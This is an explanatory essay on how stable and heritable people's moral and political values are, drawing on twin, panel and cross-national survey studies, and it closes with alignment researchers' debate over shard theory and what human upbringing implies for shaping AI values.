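Age might explain why the Danish and Minnesotan results differ. Shared influences may still be changing people's views in their twenties and thirties, and their effects may have settled by middle age. In *Sources of Stability in Social and Economic Ideological Orientations*, Ksiazkiewicz, Klemmensen and colleagues studied a Danish and an American panel over three to four years and found that the shared environment contributed to the stability of social ideology only in the younger, Danish sample. But the countries and the questions also differed, so age is only one possible explanation.

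### How stable people's values are

Researchers usually measure stability with a rank-order correlation. It is high if the people who value tradition more than others at one time still do so later, even if everyone has come to value it more. The table converts these correlations to distances using √(1 − r), as for twins, and excludes any average shift. The first three rows cover Schwartz's values and the rest cover authoritarianism.

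| Age | Years between surveys | Correlation | Average gap between a person's two scores, compared with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18 | 3 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 66% to 84% |
| 20 to 24 | 4 | 0.69 | 56% |
| 24 to 28 | 4 | 0.77 | 48% |
| From about 18 (students) | 18 | 0.59 | 64% |
| From about 40 | 15 | 0.74 | 51% |

The first row comes from *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, a study of 465 high-school students by Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues. The next two rows come from *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, in which Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) followed 270 people for eight years. Ludeke and Krueger report both results on authoritarianism, the first of which comes from Altemeyer's work.

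Part of each gap is measurement error, but a typical 18-year-old's answers are at least two-thirds as far from her own answers at 15 as from a stranger's. Identical twins are about the same distance from each other in the pooled political data. A study that compares twins at 15 measures them while their values are still changing, and some of the difference between them may disappear by 25.

Average values also shift. Between ages 20 and 28, conservation, self-transcendence and power values became more important, achievement became less important, and openness to change stayed level. Vecchione and colleagues also correlated how each person ranked their own values at one survey with how they ranked them at the next. For three-quarters of the sample, the correlation was above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the second four.

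Values tend to change together. *The Structure of Value Change* reports four studies that followed people over time, in which compatible values moved in the same direction and conflicting ones in opposite directions. For example, someone who comes to care more about conformity will usually care less about self-direction. A person's priorities therefore shift around Schwartz's circle and are seldom rearranged arbitrarily.

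Most adults' values change little over a few years. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 twice, three years apart. Their priorities were highly stable, except that the stability of women's conservation values peaked at 50 and then declined. In an American sample, *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that values were nearly as stable over three years as personality traits, and that people on average shifted away from self-interest as they aged.

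Large changes in people's lives have little effect on their political attitudes. Hatemi and Verhulst (2015), in *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, used surveys of Australian twins and their siblings from 1980 and about 1990. Between the surveys, almost half of them had married or separated, had children and changed their work or education. Their political attitudes were still often more stable than the personality traits that many psychologists think cause them, and changes in personality did not predict changes in attitudes.

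### Lasting changes and temporary ones

A correlation below 1 between people's earlier and later answers could reflect lasting changes of mind, passing moods, or misread questions. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test that separates lasting changes from temporary ones.

Two models describe how a person's answers to questions about values change over time. In the active updating model, a person starts from her last answer and adjusts it in response to what has happened since, so each change carries forward. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed tendency to answer in a certain way. Events can push her away from it for a while, but she returns to it.

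It takes three interviews to tell the models apart. Suppose a survey asks a woman whether she agrees that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home. She disagrees in 2006 and agrees in 2008. If she has updated her view, her 2008 answer predicts her 2010 answer better than her 2006 answer does. If her disposition is settled, one of the first two answers was a temporary departure from it, and because nobody can tell which, both predict her 2010 answer equally well.

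Correlations between interviews also distinguish settled dispositions from updating. If dispositions are settled, answers from any two interviews correlate equally, say at 0.60, whereas if people update their values, the correlation falls as the interviews get further apart. For example, if answers from neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.80, those from the first and third correlate at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

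Kiley and Vaisey turned this into an equation for the expected third answer:

expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the more recent of those two. Settled dispositions imply a φ of 0.5, and pure updating implies a φ of 1.

They applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of American adults three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. About 40 per cent of the questions showed no updating, and most of the rest showed only a little. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger adults, and in public behaviour such as attending church or belonging to a party. Some questions about gay rights also showed more lasting change.

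A second method gave stronger results. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, fitted versions of both models to 536 sets of data, one for each question in each panel. A settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of them and an updating model in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. An updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars, or had a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, since a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. A settled model fitted better in 89 per cent of the data sets for questions about gender and 91 per cent for questions about trust in other people.

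Slow change is hard to detect over so short a period, especially when answers are noisy. Suppose people's true attitudes correlate at 0.95 from one interview to the next, and 70 per cent of the variance in answers reflects those attitudes. Everyone is then updating, yet φ is only 0.56, close to the 0.5 that settled dispositions imply. Over 40 years, the same process would reduce the correlation between a person's first and last true attitudes to 0.95²⁰, or 0.36.

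*Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) therefore used six much longer panel studies. People changed in lasting ways over their lives, partly depending on their earlier experiences, but these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

Both sides of this debate agree that adults differ in ways that mostly persist. But a disposition that has settled by adulthood doesn't have to come from the home. Genes, friends, or a chance event at 14 could also have produced it, and the test would give the same result.

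### Choosing one's surroundings

Parents choose most of a young child's surroundings, and adults choose more of their own. A conservative student may read conservative newspapers and make conservative friends, who then confirm her views. Behavioural geneticists call this active gene–environment correlation when genetic differences incline people to make such choices. In evocative correlation, other people respond to someone's inherited traits, as when they draw an argumentative child into debates.

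The twin model counts the effects of both as genetic. This is the usual explanation for why heritability rises when people leave home, though Byrnes attributes the rise to inborn differences in what people find rewarding.

A simple calculation shows when choosing one's surroundings would widen an early difference. Let x be how far a person's attitude lies from the population's midpoint. Each year she moves a fraction k of the way toward the average attitude of the people around her. That average is c × x, where c depends on how she chooses her company:

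x(next year) = x × (1 + k(c − 1))

Suppose k is 0.10 and two sisters start on opposite sides of the midpoint. If they mix with people at random, c is 0, and after ten years the gap between them shrinks to 35 per cent of its original size. If each chooses people who think as she does, c is 1 and the gap doesn't change. The gap grows only if their friends are more extreme than they are; if c is 1.5, it is 63 per cent wider after ten years.

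On this model, choosing like-minded company mainly preserves differences that random mixing would reduce. That would help explain why adults' attitudes are so stable. The effect applies equally to differences that arose by chance. If one identical twin happens to join a church youth group at 15 and her sister doesn't, each may then find friends who reinforce her values.

There is less evidence that differences keep widening. In TwinLife, scores on authoritarianism and social dominance varied more at 27 than at 15, as expected if people choose their own surroundings. But Kandler and colleagues traced the growing spread in authoritarianism to influences that twins share, not to genes. The Minnesotan identical twins also differed about as much in their fifties as at 40, so any widening had probably stopped by 40.

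People can also choose surroundings that suit the way their parents raised them. A woman from a devout home may marry a devout man and join a congregation like the one she grew up in. Her husband and friends then expect to see her at church, even though her parents no longer make her go.

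## Moral values within and between societies

Nearly all the twins and adoptees described so far grew up in rich countries, most of them Western. *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* (Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of almost every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, in which 94 per cent of the twin pairs came from Western populations. Almost 60 per cent came from the US, the UK and Australia, and another 25 per cent from the Nordic countries. Only 2 per cent came from outside the West and north-east Asia.

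Children in one country share its laws, schools and ideas of decent behaviour, whichever home they grow up in. A twin study within that country can't measure their effect, just as comparing AI models trained on similar text can't measure the effect of that text.

### Adding a second society

Statisticians call it restriction of range when a cause hardly varies within a sample. On the invented tradition scale, the variance within one society was 100, with 40 from genes, 20 from homes and 40 left over. Suppose researchers add an equal number of twins from a second society, where the variance has the same three parts but the average is 10 points higher because the whole society values tradition more. Each society's average is then 5 points from the overall average, which adds 5² = 25 to the variance. Both twins in a pair belong to the same society, so the extra 25 makes twins of either kind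 more alike, and the twin model includes it in shared environment (C).

| Sample | Total variance | A | C | E | Average gap, identical twins | Average gap, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One society | 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 7.1 | 11.3 |
| Two societies, 10 points apart | 125 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| Two societies, 20 points apart | 200 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 7.1 | 16.1 |

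When the societies are 20 points apart, the shared-environment share (C) triples and the genetic share (A) halves, although no individual has changed. Identical twins still differ by 7.1 points, but that is now 44 per cent of the gap between strangers, down from 63 per cent.

The twin model would also count an average genetic difference between the two populations as C, because fraternal twins share it fully. This difference would probably be a small part of the total. Uchiyama and colleagues cite a finding that cultural differences between neighbouring countries are about ten times as large as genetic ones.

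The pooled study of political attitudes averaged estimates from several countries, but each estimate came from within one country, so the average still leaves out the differences between countries.

### How culture changes heritability

Uchiyama and colleagues also argue that heritability itself rises and falls as ideas and practices spread through a society. In their model:

heritability = G / (G + N + (best − worst)²/12)

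G is the genetic variance, and N is the variance from surroundings that culture doesn't shape, such as climate. "Best" and "worst" are the effects of the most and least favourable cultural conditions anyone in the society experiences, for example its best and worst schools. In the model, all conditions between the two are equally common, and an even spread of width w has a variance of w²/12.

Suppose G is 40, N is 10, and the best and worst schools are 30 points apart. Schools then contribute 30²/12 = 75 to the variance, and heritability is 40/125, or 0.32. If the worst schools improve until the gap is 12 points, schools contribute 12 to the variance and heritability rises to 0.65. When the best schools adopt a new method, heritability falls, and it recovers as the other schools copy them.

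Uchiyama and colleagues illustrate this with a study of reading tests. Among Australian twins, the heritability of reading scores was 0.84 in kindergarten and 0.80 in the first grade. Among Swedish and Norwegian twins, it was 0.33 in kindergarten and 0.79 in the first grade. Australian kindergartens teach reading, but Scandinavian children aren't taught it at school until the first grade, so before then their reading depends largely on what their parents teach them. Once the Scandinavian twins started first grade, the share of variance due to shared environment fell by almost as much as heritability rose.

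Culture can also hide genetic differences or bring them out. Sunscreen reduces the effect of genes for fair skin on who gets skin cancer. In the US, the heritability of the number of children people have rose in the middle of the 20th century, probably because more kinds of family became acceptable. Where everyone has to marry young and have a large family, an inherited inclination to have few children makes little difference.

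A strict norm of that kind could reduce value spread itself. A village that shuns anyone who misses prayers may get both a devout woman and her indifferent identical twin to attend, though it is less clear whether the indifferent twin would come to value prayer. Better schools for the worst-off, by contrast, would leave identical twins as far apart as before.

Uchiyama and colleagues predict that heritability will generally be higher in culturally uniform societies than in diverse ones, except where culture hides genetic differences. Their examples of uniform societies include Pakistan and Indonesia, and their examples of diverse ones include Brazil and Australia. Testing the prediction for moral values would require twin studies in many countries that have none.

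Shuker and Dickins (2022), in *Measuring heritability*, agree that culture can influence heritability estimates, but they don't think it was ever plausible to aim for estimates that generalise across societies. *Missing compared to what?* raises a different problem, that a model's estimate of the genetic contribution can fall sharply when the model allows for cultural inheritance. On any of these views, we can't infer the figure for Nigeria from an A of 0.40 for political attitudes in the West.

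A pattern within countries can even reverse between them. In the US and France, people who live farther north have less vitamin D, as expected from the weaker sun. But northern European countries have higher levels than southern ones, probably in part because people there eat more oily fish and cod liver oil. Similarly, a researcher who knew why some Swedes value obedience more than others do wouldn't therefore know why Swedes differ from Pakistanis.

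### Differences between and within countries

To measure how much a society matters, researchers divide the variance between countries by the total variance. The result, called the intraclass correlation, is also the correlation between two people picked at random from the same country, so researchers can compare it with correlations between siblings.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more consensus than disagreement about values across countries. They used three datasets: students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359), and the World Values Survey in 62 countries (84,887). Values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence were important nearly everywhere. Only conformity looked like a value that people share within a culture but not across cultures. Fischer and Schwartz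 concluded that culture does not determine people's values in any strong sense.

In *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) later checked many more subjects, analysing 243 World Values Survey questions answered by 87,882 people in 59 countries. The last column of the table shows some of their figures as distances, converted using √(1 − r) as for twins.

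| Subject | Variance between countries | Average gap between compatriots, compared with two people from anywhere in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 83% |
| Religion | 26% | 86% |
| Corruption | 17% | 91% |
| Migration | 17% | 91% |
| Economy | 13% | 93% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 95% |

On every topic, people differed more within countries than between them. The importance of family hardly varied between countries, while the importance of religion varied much more. Saucier and colleagues (2014) had found a similar pattern, with the largest differences between countries in religion, family roles and ethnonationalism, and moderate ones in moral foundations.

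Growing up in the same country seems to bring people closer on sexuality than growing up in the same home does. Two people from the same country are 17 per cent closer than two people from anywhere in the sample, while in the pooled political data, unrelated children raised in one home were only 9 per cent closer than strangers.

To combine the effects of home and country, suppose the home accounts for 18 per cent of the variance in views on sexuality within every country, as it does for political attitudes. The home would then account for 12 per cent of the worldwide variance (0.18 × 0.69), and adding the 31 per cent between countries gives a worldwide C of 0.43. Unrelated children from one home would be 75 per cent as far apart as two people picked at random from the whole sample. Most of that C comes from differences between countries, which a twin study in a single country would miss.

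Measurement error understates the share of variation that lies between countries. One person's answer to a single question is noisy, but the noise mostly cancels out in an average over more than a thousand people. If the questions had a reliability of 0.60, countries would account for 52 per cent of the true variance in views on sexuality instead of 31 per cent, and 15 per cent in views on science instead of 9 per cent. So most of the variation in views on science clearly lies within countries, but this is uncertain for views on sexuality.

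Other problems can exaggerate or hide differences between countries. A mistranslated question, or a national habit of choosing extreme answers, creates differences that aren't real. People may also judge themselves against their neighbours, which hides real differences. For example, a devout woman in a devout country may call herself only moderately religious. Fischer and Schwartz tested for answering habits and for comparison with neighbours, and ruled out both as explanations of their results.

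### Four decades of divergence

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, asked whether countries' values have become more alike since 1981. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that the World Values Survey has asked in each of its seven rounds. They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and calculated the standard deviation of those averages in each round.

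Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first and last rounds, the standard deviation rose by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94 per cent on prostitution, by 61 per cent on euthanasia, and by 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of respondents who named obedience fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

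A population's genes change very little in 40 years, apart from migration. The Australian and Pakistani figures are therefore good evidence that something in a society's environment can change its values a lot.

The percentages may exaggerate the divergence because the survey covered few countries at first. One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses used 11 countries from the first round and 52 from the last. They therefore repeated the comparison with 33 countries that had taken part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Values in those countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly after that, so the divergence seems to have slowed. The 40 questions also cover only some values, and the survey may miss groups such as indigenous peoples.

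Much of the divergence comes from rich Western countries, which have become more tolerant of individual choices while average views in Asia and Africa have stayed about the same. Growing wealth can't fully explain this. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On the scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

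Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend. Countries whose citizens agreed more with one another also tended to differ more from the rest of the world.

### Cooperation in 60 societies

Surveys reach mostly modern states. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for shared morals in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. According to their theory, morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of cooperation that keep arising when people live together. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

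- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting what others already possess

Vridar's *Universals of morality without god* (2024) quotes an account of the study from a book by Whitehouse. The researchers chose societies from six world regions to make the sample diverse and reduce the chance that one society had taken its morals from another. They found 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours in 3,460 paragraphs from 400 documents. The behaviour counted as good in 961 of these judgements. The exception came from a remote Micronesian island, where people approved of open theft.

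These totals make the records look more complete than they are. Sixty societies and seven behaviours give 420 combinations, so the 962 judgements average just over two per combination, and some combinations have none. *Gods are watching and so what?* criticises studies of coded ethnographies in general for missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding. An anthropologist may also record that villagers praise generosity without recording whether they think it should extend to outsiders.

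The 60-society study's result also depends on which behaviours it covered. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust, which moral foundations theory covers under purity. Many rules about sex are rules about purity, and sexuality is the subject on which countries differed most in the World Values Survey. The study is therefore strong evidence of agreement about cooperation but provides little evidence about the rest of morality.

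### Dilemmas around the world

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't save everyone. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. On average, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength, and the preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Most of the visitors were young, educated men, so their answers may not represent their countries.

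*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used trolley dilemmas instead, collecting 70,000 responses to three versions in ten languages. The differences between versions affected people's answers in the same way everywhere, but countries differed substantially in how acceptable people found sacrificing one person to save several. People were more likely to reject the sacrifice in countries where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that refusing to sacrifice someone makes a person look like a trustworthy companion, which matters more where companions are hard to replace.

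*Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that typically about four-fifths of participants approve of pulling a lever to divert the trolley towards one person, but only about half approve of pushing a large man off a bridge to stop it. Acceptance of the sacrifice was also high in the Nicaraguan farming population it studied, which an online survey would be unlikely to reach, so it isn't peculiar to people who answer online questionnaires.

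Translation also complicates comparisons between countries, because answers to dilemmas depend on the wording of the question. If the word used for "acceptable" is closer to "permitted" in one language and to "admirable" in another, people in two countries with the same morals could give different answers.

### Ranking what is good

People who agree that loyalty and honesty are both good may still disagree about whether to report a friend who steals, because the answer depends on which matters more.

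*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared how countries rank Schwartz's ten basic values. It used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, plus samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 countries and about 19,000 students from 54. In all three sets of samples, benevolence had the highest average rating and power the lowest, with self-direction and universalism close behind benevolence. A typical country's ten averages correlated at 0.90 or more with those of the other countries.

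The main exception was in Africa, where conformity had the highest average rating, and self-direction an unusually low one, in all the samples of black teachers and students. African students' average ratings correlated at only 0.73 with the worldwide averages, but at 0.94 with those of other African countries. Students in Fiji and the Philippines also put conformity first.

The survey was available in 39 languages. Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that rating abstract words on a numerical scale doesn't suit everyone. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not clearly separate several of the ten values. This probably explains part of the African difference, though the other African samples ranked the values the same way.

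Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking by what groups need to survive: first cooperation among people who live closely together, then productive work, then some satisfaction of individual desires. Outside Africa, countries' rankings were hardly more similar to those of their own region than to those of the world as a whole, so copying between neighbours is unlikely to be the main reason for the agreement.

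Country averages can agree closely even when individual people disagree widely. Suppose each person's ten ratings combine a pattern common to everyone with a personal pattern, and the two vary equally. The ratings of two people would then correlate at 0.50. But the personal patterns nearly cancel out in an average over 200 people, so the averages of two groups of that size would correlate at 0.995. A correlation of 0.90 between countries is therefore compatible with large differences between neighbours, or between twins.

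People generally differ more in how they rank good things than in what they count as good, at least where cooperation is concerned. Curry and colleagues found that cooperation was considered good in all but one of 962 judgements. Rankings differ between African and other samples, and also between groups that might be expected to agree, such as teachers and their students. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.93 but differed significantly on eight of the ten values, with teachers giving more weight to security, tradition and conformity.

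Some of this contrast comes from differences in measurement. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a behaviour was considered good or bad, while Schwartz and Bardi's respondents chose from nine ratings, which allowed far more variation. If the people in the 60 societies had rated bravery on the same nine-point scale, their ratings would probably have differed too.

Outside cooperation, people also disagree about whether some acts are wrong at all. In the latest surveys, acceptance of divorce averaged 0.74 in Australia and 0.15 in Pakistan. A Pakistani respondent who says that divorce is never justifiable may not be weighing personal freedom against anything, so it may be inaccurate to describe the gap as a difference in ranking, with Australians putting freedom above family duty.

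## The dispute among alignment researchers over what human upbringing shows

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems want what their developers intend. Since 2022, several alignment researchers have disagreed about what a developer can learn from the way children acquire values. They argued mostly in essays and comments on online forums, so objections and answers often appeared within days of each other.

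### People as evidence about learning

In July 2022 Alex Turner, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the field was neglecting its best evidence, which was human beings. Nobody knew how to build an AI system that reliably cares about a real object, such as diamonds. Some researchers had approached the problem through idealised mathematical agents that nobody could run. Turner pointed out that some people do care about diamonds. Their brains once had no concept of a diamond and later valued diamonds, so some physical process must produce that change. Nothing guarantees that such a process exists for the idealised agents. Turner credited this approach to Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University.

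Turner wanted to know how the process works, not how often it turns out well. Critics replied that people behave decently partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that they treat animals, which have far less power, much worse. Turner's defenders answered that some people, including many vegans, do care about animals for their own sake. An engineer might make the process that produced this concern stronger than it is in people, just as cargo planes use the same principles of flight as birds but lift far more.

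Differences between siblings make the example harder to use. If a vegan's identical twin eats meat, nearly the same genes and the same home led to two attitudes towards animals. A developer who copied the whole process might get the vegan's concern on one attempt and the twin's indifference on the next. To get the concern reliably, the developer would need to know what made the twins differ.

Turner also thought that many researchers were using the wrong comparison. They often cite evolution as a warning, because it selected people for having children and people then invented contraception. Turner argued that training an AI system is more like what happens to one brain in one lifetime than like evolution.

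### Shard theory

In September 2022 Pope and Turner published shard theory, an account of what happens in that lifetime. According to the theory, people are born with simple reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar, and learn nearly everything else they value. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out roughly random in their details, and that the brain learns both by predicting what it will sense next and from reward.

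A shard is a learned tendency to pursue something in certain situations because similar behaviour led to reward in the past. Turner gave the example of a child with a reward circuit that fires when the child is hungry and tastes sugar. The same circuit can teach the child to want lollipops or chocolate, depending on which is available. An adult's values are something like a set of bargains among many shards. Pope estimates that most shards are no more sophisticated than a thermostat.

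Pope and Turner argued that most values can't be innate. A person's concept of death is a pattern of connections among brain cells that forms in slightly different places in different people, and some small children don't have it at all. Genes therefore can't contain an instruction to connect this concept to fear, because it has no fixed location. They can, however, use signals from the senses, whose location is predictable. Newly hatched birds, for example, become attached to whatever shows certain simple visual features early in life, usually a parent but sometimes a human.

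Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whose picture of the brain strongly influenced the theory, notes that humans have about 25,000 genes but roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells. He guesses that describing the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while listing everything one adult likes would take millions or billions.

Shard theory allows for a good deal of value spread. Two children with identical reward circuits can end up wanting different things if they come across different things first. The theory doesn't predict how often this happens, or whether later experience makes the children's values converge.

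### Miller's critique and Pope's reply

In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that shard theory was a new version of the blank slate, the idea that nearly everything in the mind comes from experience. He accepted that no serious theory assumes a completely blank slate. But he thought that Pope and Turner gave genes too small a role, and that heritability research had already refuted their view.

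Miller's main evidence was that many political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, while the shared home has little effect on most of them. The Western twin studies of political attitudes broadly agree. He also argued that the heritability of many traits rises as experience accumulates, when it should fall if genes only set up a few crude rewards before birth. Brain-imaging studies find genetic influences throughout the cortex, which shard theory describes as mostly learned, as well as in the older regions that handle reward.

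Miller also rejected the argument about the death concept. Genes don't need to find a finished heart to build one. They produce slightly different hearts, and selection keeps the ones that work. He saw no reason why fear should be different. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that face backwards and detect predators, and he considered these eyes a fear of death built into the body.

Pope replied that he was surprised to see shard theory described as a blank slate. His rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He wrote that the theory is about the mechanisms through which genes can influence values, and that it makes no strong prediction about heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Turner added that evolution can certainly select genes that tend to produce people who favour their own group, but he thought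 it couldn't specify a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death.

In reply, Byrnes agreed that genes fix the cortex's large-scale wiring, but compared it to an image-recognition network before training. The programmer has decided which layers connect to which, but the weights are still random, so the network has to learn to recognize images from scratch. Genetic differences in the layout would show up on brain scans even if people learned all their values.

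Miller's evidence refutes the view that parents and culture instil values in children who start out much the same, which some of shard theory's readers may have held. But it doesn't show that values are innate in the sense Pope and Turner denied, because heritability doesn't measure how genes affect behaviour. A reader of one of Byrnes's essays gave snake phobia as an example. Infants seem to pay extra attention to snakes without being afraid of them. If some people inherit a stronger tendency to do this, they will notice more frightening things about snakes and develop more phobias. Snake phobia would then be heritable even though everyone who has it learned it.

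Pope's reply defends shard theory against the twin studies, but if the theory fits a heritability of 0.2 as well as one of 0.6, those studies can't support it either. The theory would need to predict something more specific, such as which experiences turn a given reward into a given value. After several exchanges, Miller wrote that he and Turner seemed to agree on most points. Miller was asking what behaviour evolution had favoured, while Turner was asking how a brain could come to produce it.

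### Inherited rewards and learned values

Byrnes thinks the two sides' views are compatible. In *Heritability, behaviorism, and within-lifetime RL* (2023), he accepts both that personality depends much more on genes than on parenting and that people learn their goals from reward, through reinforcement learning (RL). He reconciles these claims by arguing that people inherit different reward functions, so they find different things pleasant and over the years settle into the ways of living that suit them.

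Innate rewards can take a long time to affect a person's values. Byrnes imagines Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. She grows up in a sheltered home where nobody argues for them, so she isn't an authoritarian child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, comes across the arguments, and likes them. Her genes haven't changed, but they only affect her politics once she encounters these arguments. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what sort of reward would have this effect.

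The process can also work through physical traits. A commenter on the essay suggested that someone who inherits a small, weak frame has more reason to fear aggressive people, and so may learn to be anxious without inheriting any special tendency to anxiety.

A simple model shows how learned values can look almost entirely genetic. Let h be the attitude that a home teaches and g the attitude that best suits a person's innate rewards. She leaves home with attitude h, and each year she moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards g. After t years her attitude is:

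attitude = g + 0.9ᵗ × (h − g)

Suppose that g and h vary equally between people and are unrelated, that g depends only on additive genetic differences, and that there is no chance variation or measurement error. The shared environment (C) then accounts for all the variation on the day people leave home, 68 per cent after five years, 22 per cent after ten and 2 per cent after twenty. A twin study of people in their forties would attribute almost all the variation to genes, even though everyone in the model learned their attitude from experience. Byrnes's account therefore predicts Miller's observation that heritability often rises with age.

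The evidence is more mixed, since the shared home still seemed to influence the Minnesota twins' authoritarianism in their fifties. Byrnes allows for some lasting effects of childhood, such as regional accents and some phobias. But he thinks most people "shake the jar" enough by moving, changing jobs and falling in love to discover what suits them. Another commenter doubts this, because there are so many possible ways to live that a person might need more than a lifetime to get from the one her parents raised her in to the best one.

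Byrnes's account explains the genetic share (A) and the small shared-environment share (C) better than it explains the unshared remainder (E). Identical twins should have nearly the same innate rewards, and twins raised together start from the same home, so under the simple model they would not differ. They do differ, either because chance in early development gives them slightly different rewards, as Mitchell's argument about developmental noise would suggest, or because they settle into different lives that suit the same rewards about equally well. The second possibility matters more for AI, because it would mean that a developer could use exactly the same reward function twice and get two different sets of values.

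### What parents can't control

Parents can't choose their child's reward function or see what the child is thinking. Byrnes compares the reward a child who enjoys defiance gets from defiant thoughts with the reward from parents' praise. A defiant thought is rewarding immediately, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Praise comes a few times a day, sometimes rewards the wrong thing because the child didn't get caught, and may not feel good to the child. On this view, it isn't surprising that the child learns more from the defiant thoughts.

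In his 2025 essay on heritability, Byrnes discusses a rule of thumb that follows from the weak effect of the home: what parents do makes little difference to the kind of adult their child becomes. He thinks the rule is often right, but that it applies to ordinary middle-class homes and not to severe neglect, poverty or new ways of raising children. Parents also give their children ideas that might otherwise never occur to them. For example, a child who grows up in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana, is much more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because the child knows the town exists and what living there is like.

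Small effects can be worth having too. Good parenting won't turn the weakest student in a school into a genius, but it might help him keep a job and stay out of prison. Twin studies can easily miss a shift of that size among other differences between people. A happy childhood is also good in itself, even if it has no effect on an adult's personality test results.

Another of Byrnes's conditions, which bears directly on AI, is that some methods might work well but be too rare to show up in the statistics. His example is David Burns, a psychiatrist who says he can often relieve severe depression in one long session. If Burns adopted a child, the child might learn unusual control over their emotions. Twin studies can't test this, because hardly any of the twins had a parent like Burns. They also can't show what an AI developer could achieve with methods that no parent has.

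A participant in a discussion with Turner guessed that paying ordinary parents to raise children who love playing the piano would increase the share who do from 3 per cent to perhaps 35 per cent. But the participant thought that most values pass from parents to children without anyone trying. Turner answered that if children differ because their reward circuits or learning processes differ, this is good news for developers, who choose both for an AI system.

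Byrnes agrees that developers have this advantage. He expects they would eventually succeed if they could read an AI system's thoughts perfectly and reward it whenever its plans matched their wishes. But they can't yet read those thoughts reliably. They also have to decide which reward function to write, whereas evolution has already given children rewards that make most of them care about other people to some degree.

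### How reliably rewards produce common motives

Nora Belrose and Pope made the optimistic case in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argued that parents and societies shape children with crude tools, such as role models, rewards and punishments, and still do quite well, since most people absorb their culture's values and are reasonably kind. Many are selfish when they can get away with it, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents want. Belrose and Pope blamed these failures on the crude tools, since nobody can adjust a child's brain directly.

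The brain's own reward system has better access because it changes connections between brain cells. Although its rules are fairly simple, it gives nearly everyone certain motives, such as care for one's children and empathy for friends. They wrote that "when it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." Developers' tools are even more precise. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how each of a model's weights should change to improve its score.

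In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes objects that Pope and Belrose's account of children mixes two explanations: that people have innate drives to fit in and care about others, and that parents and society shape them into decent adults. He favours the first. Crediting parents with their children's kindness seems to him almost as absurd as crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would take a few hundred lines of code to describe, but nobody knows what those lines are.

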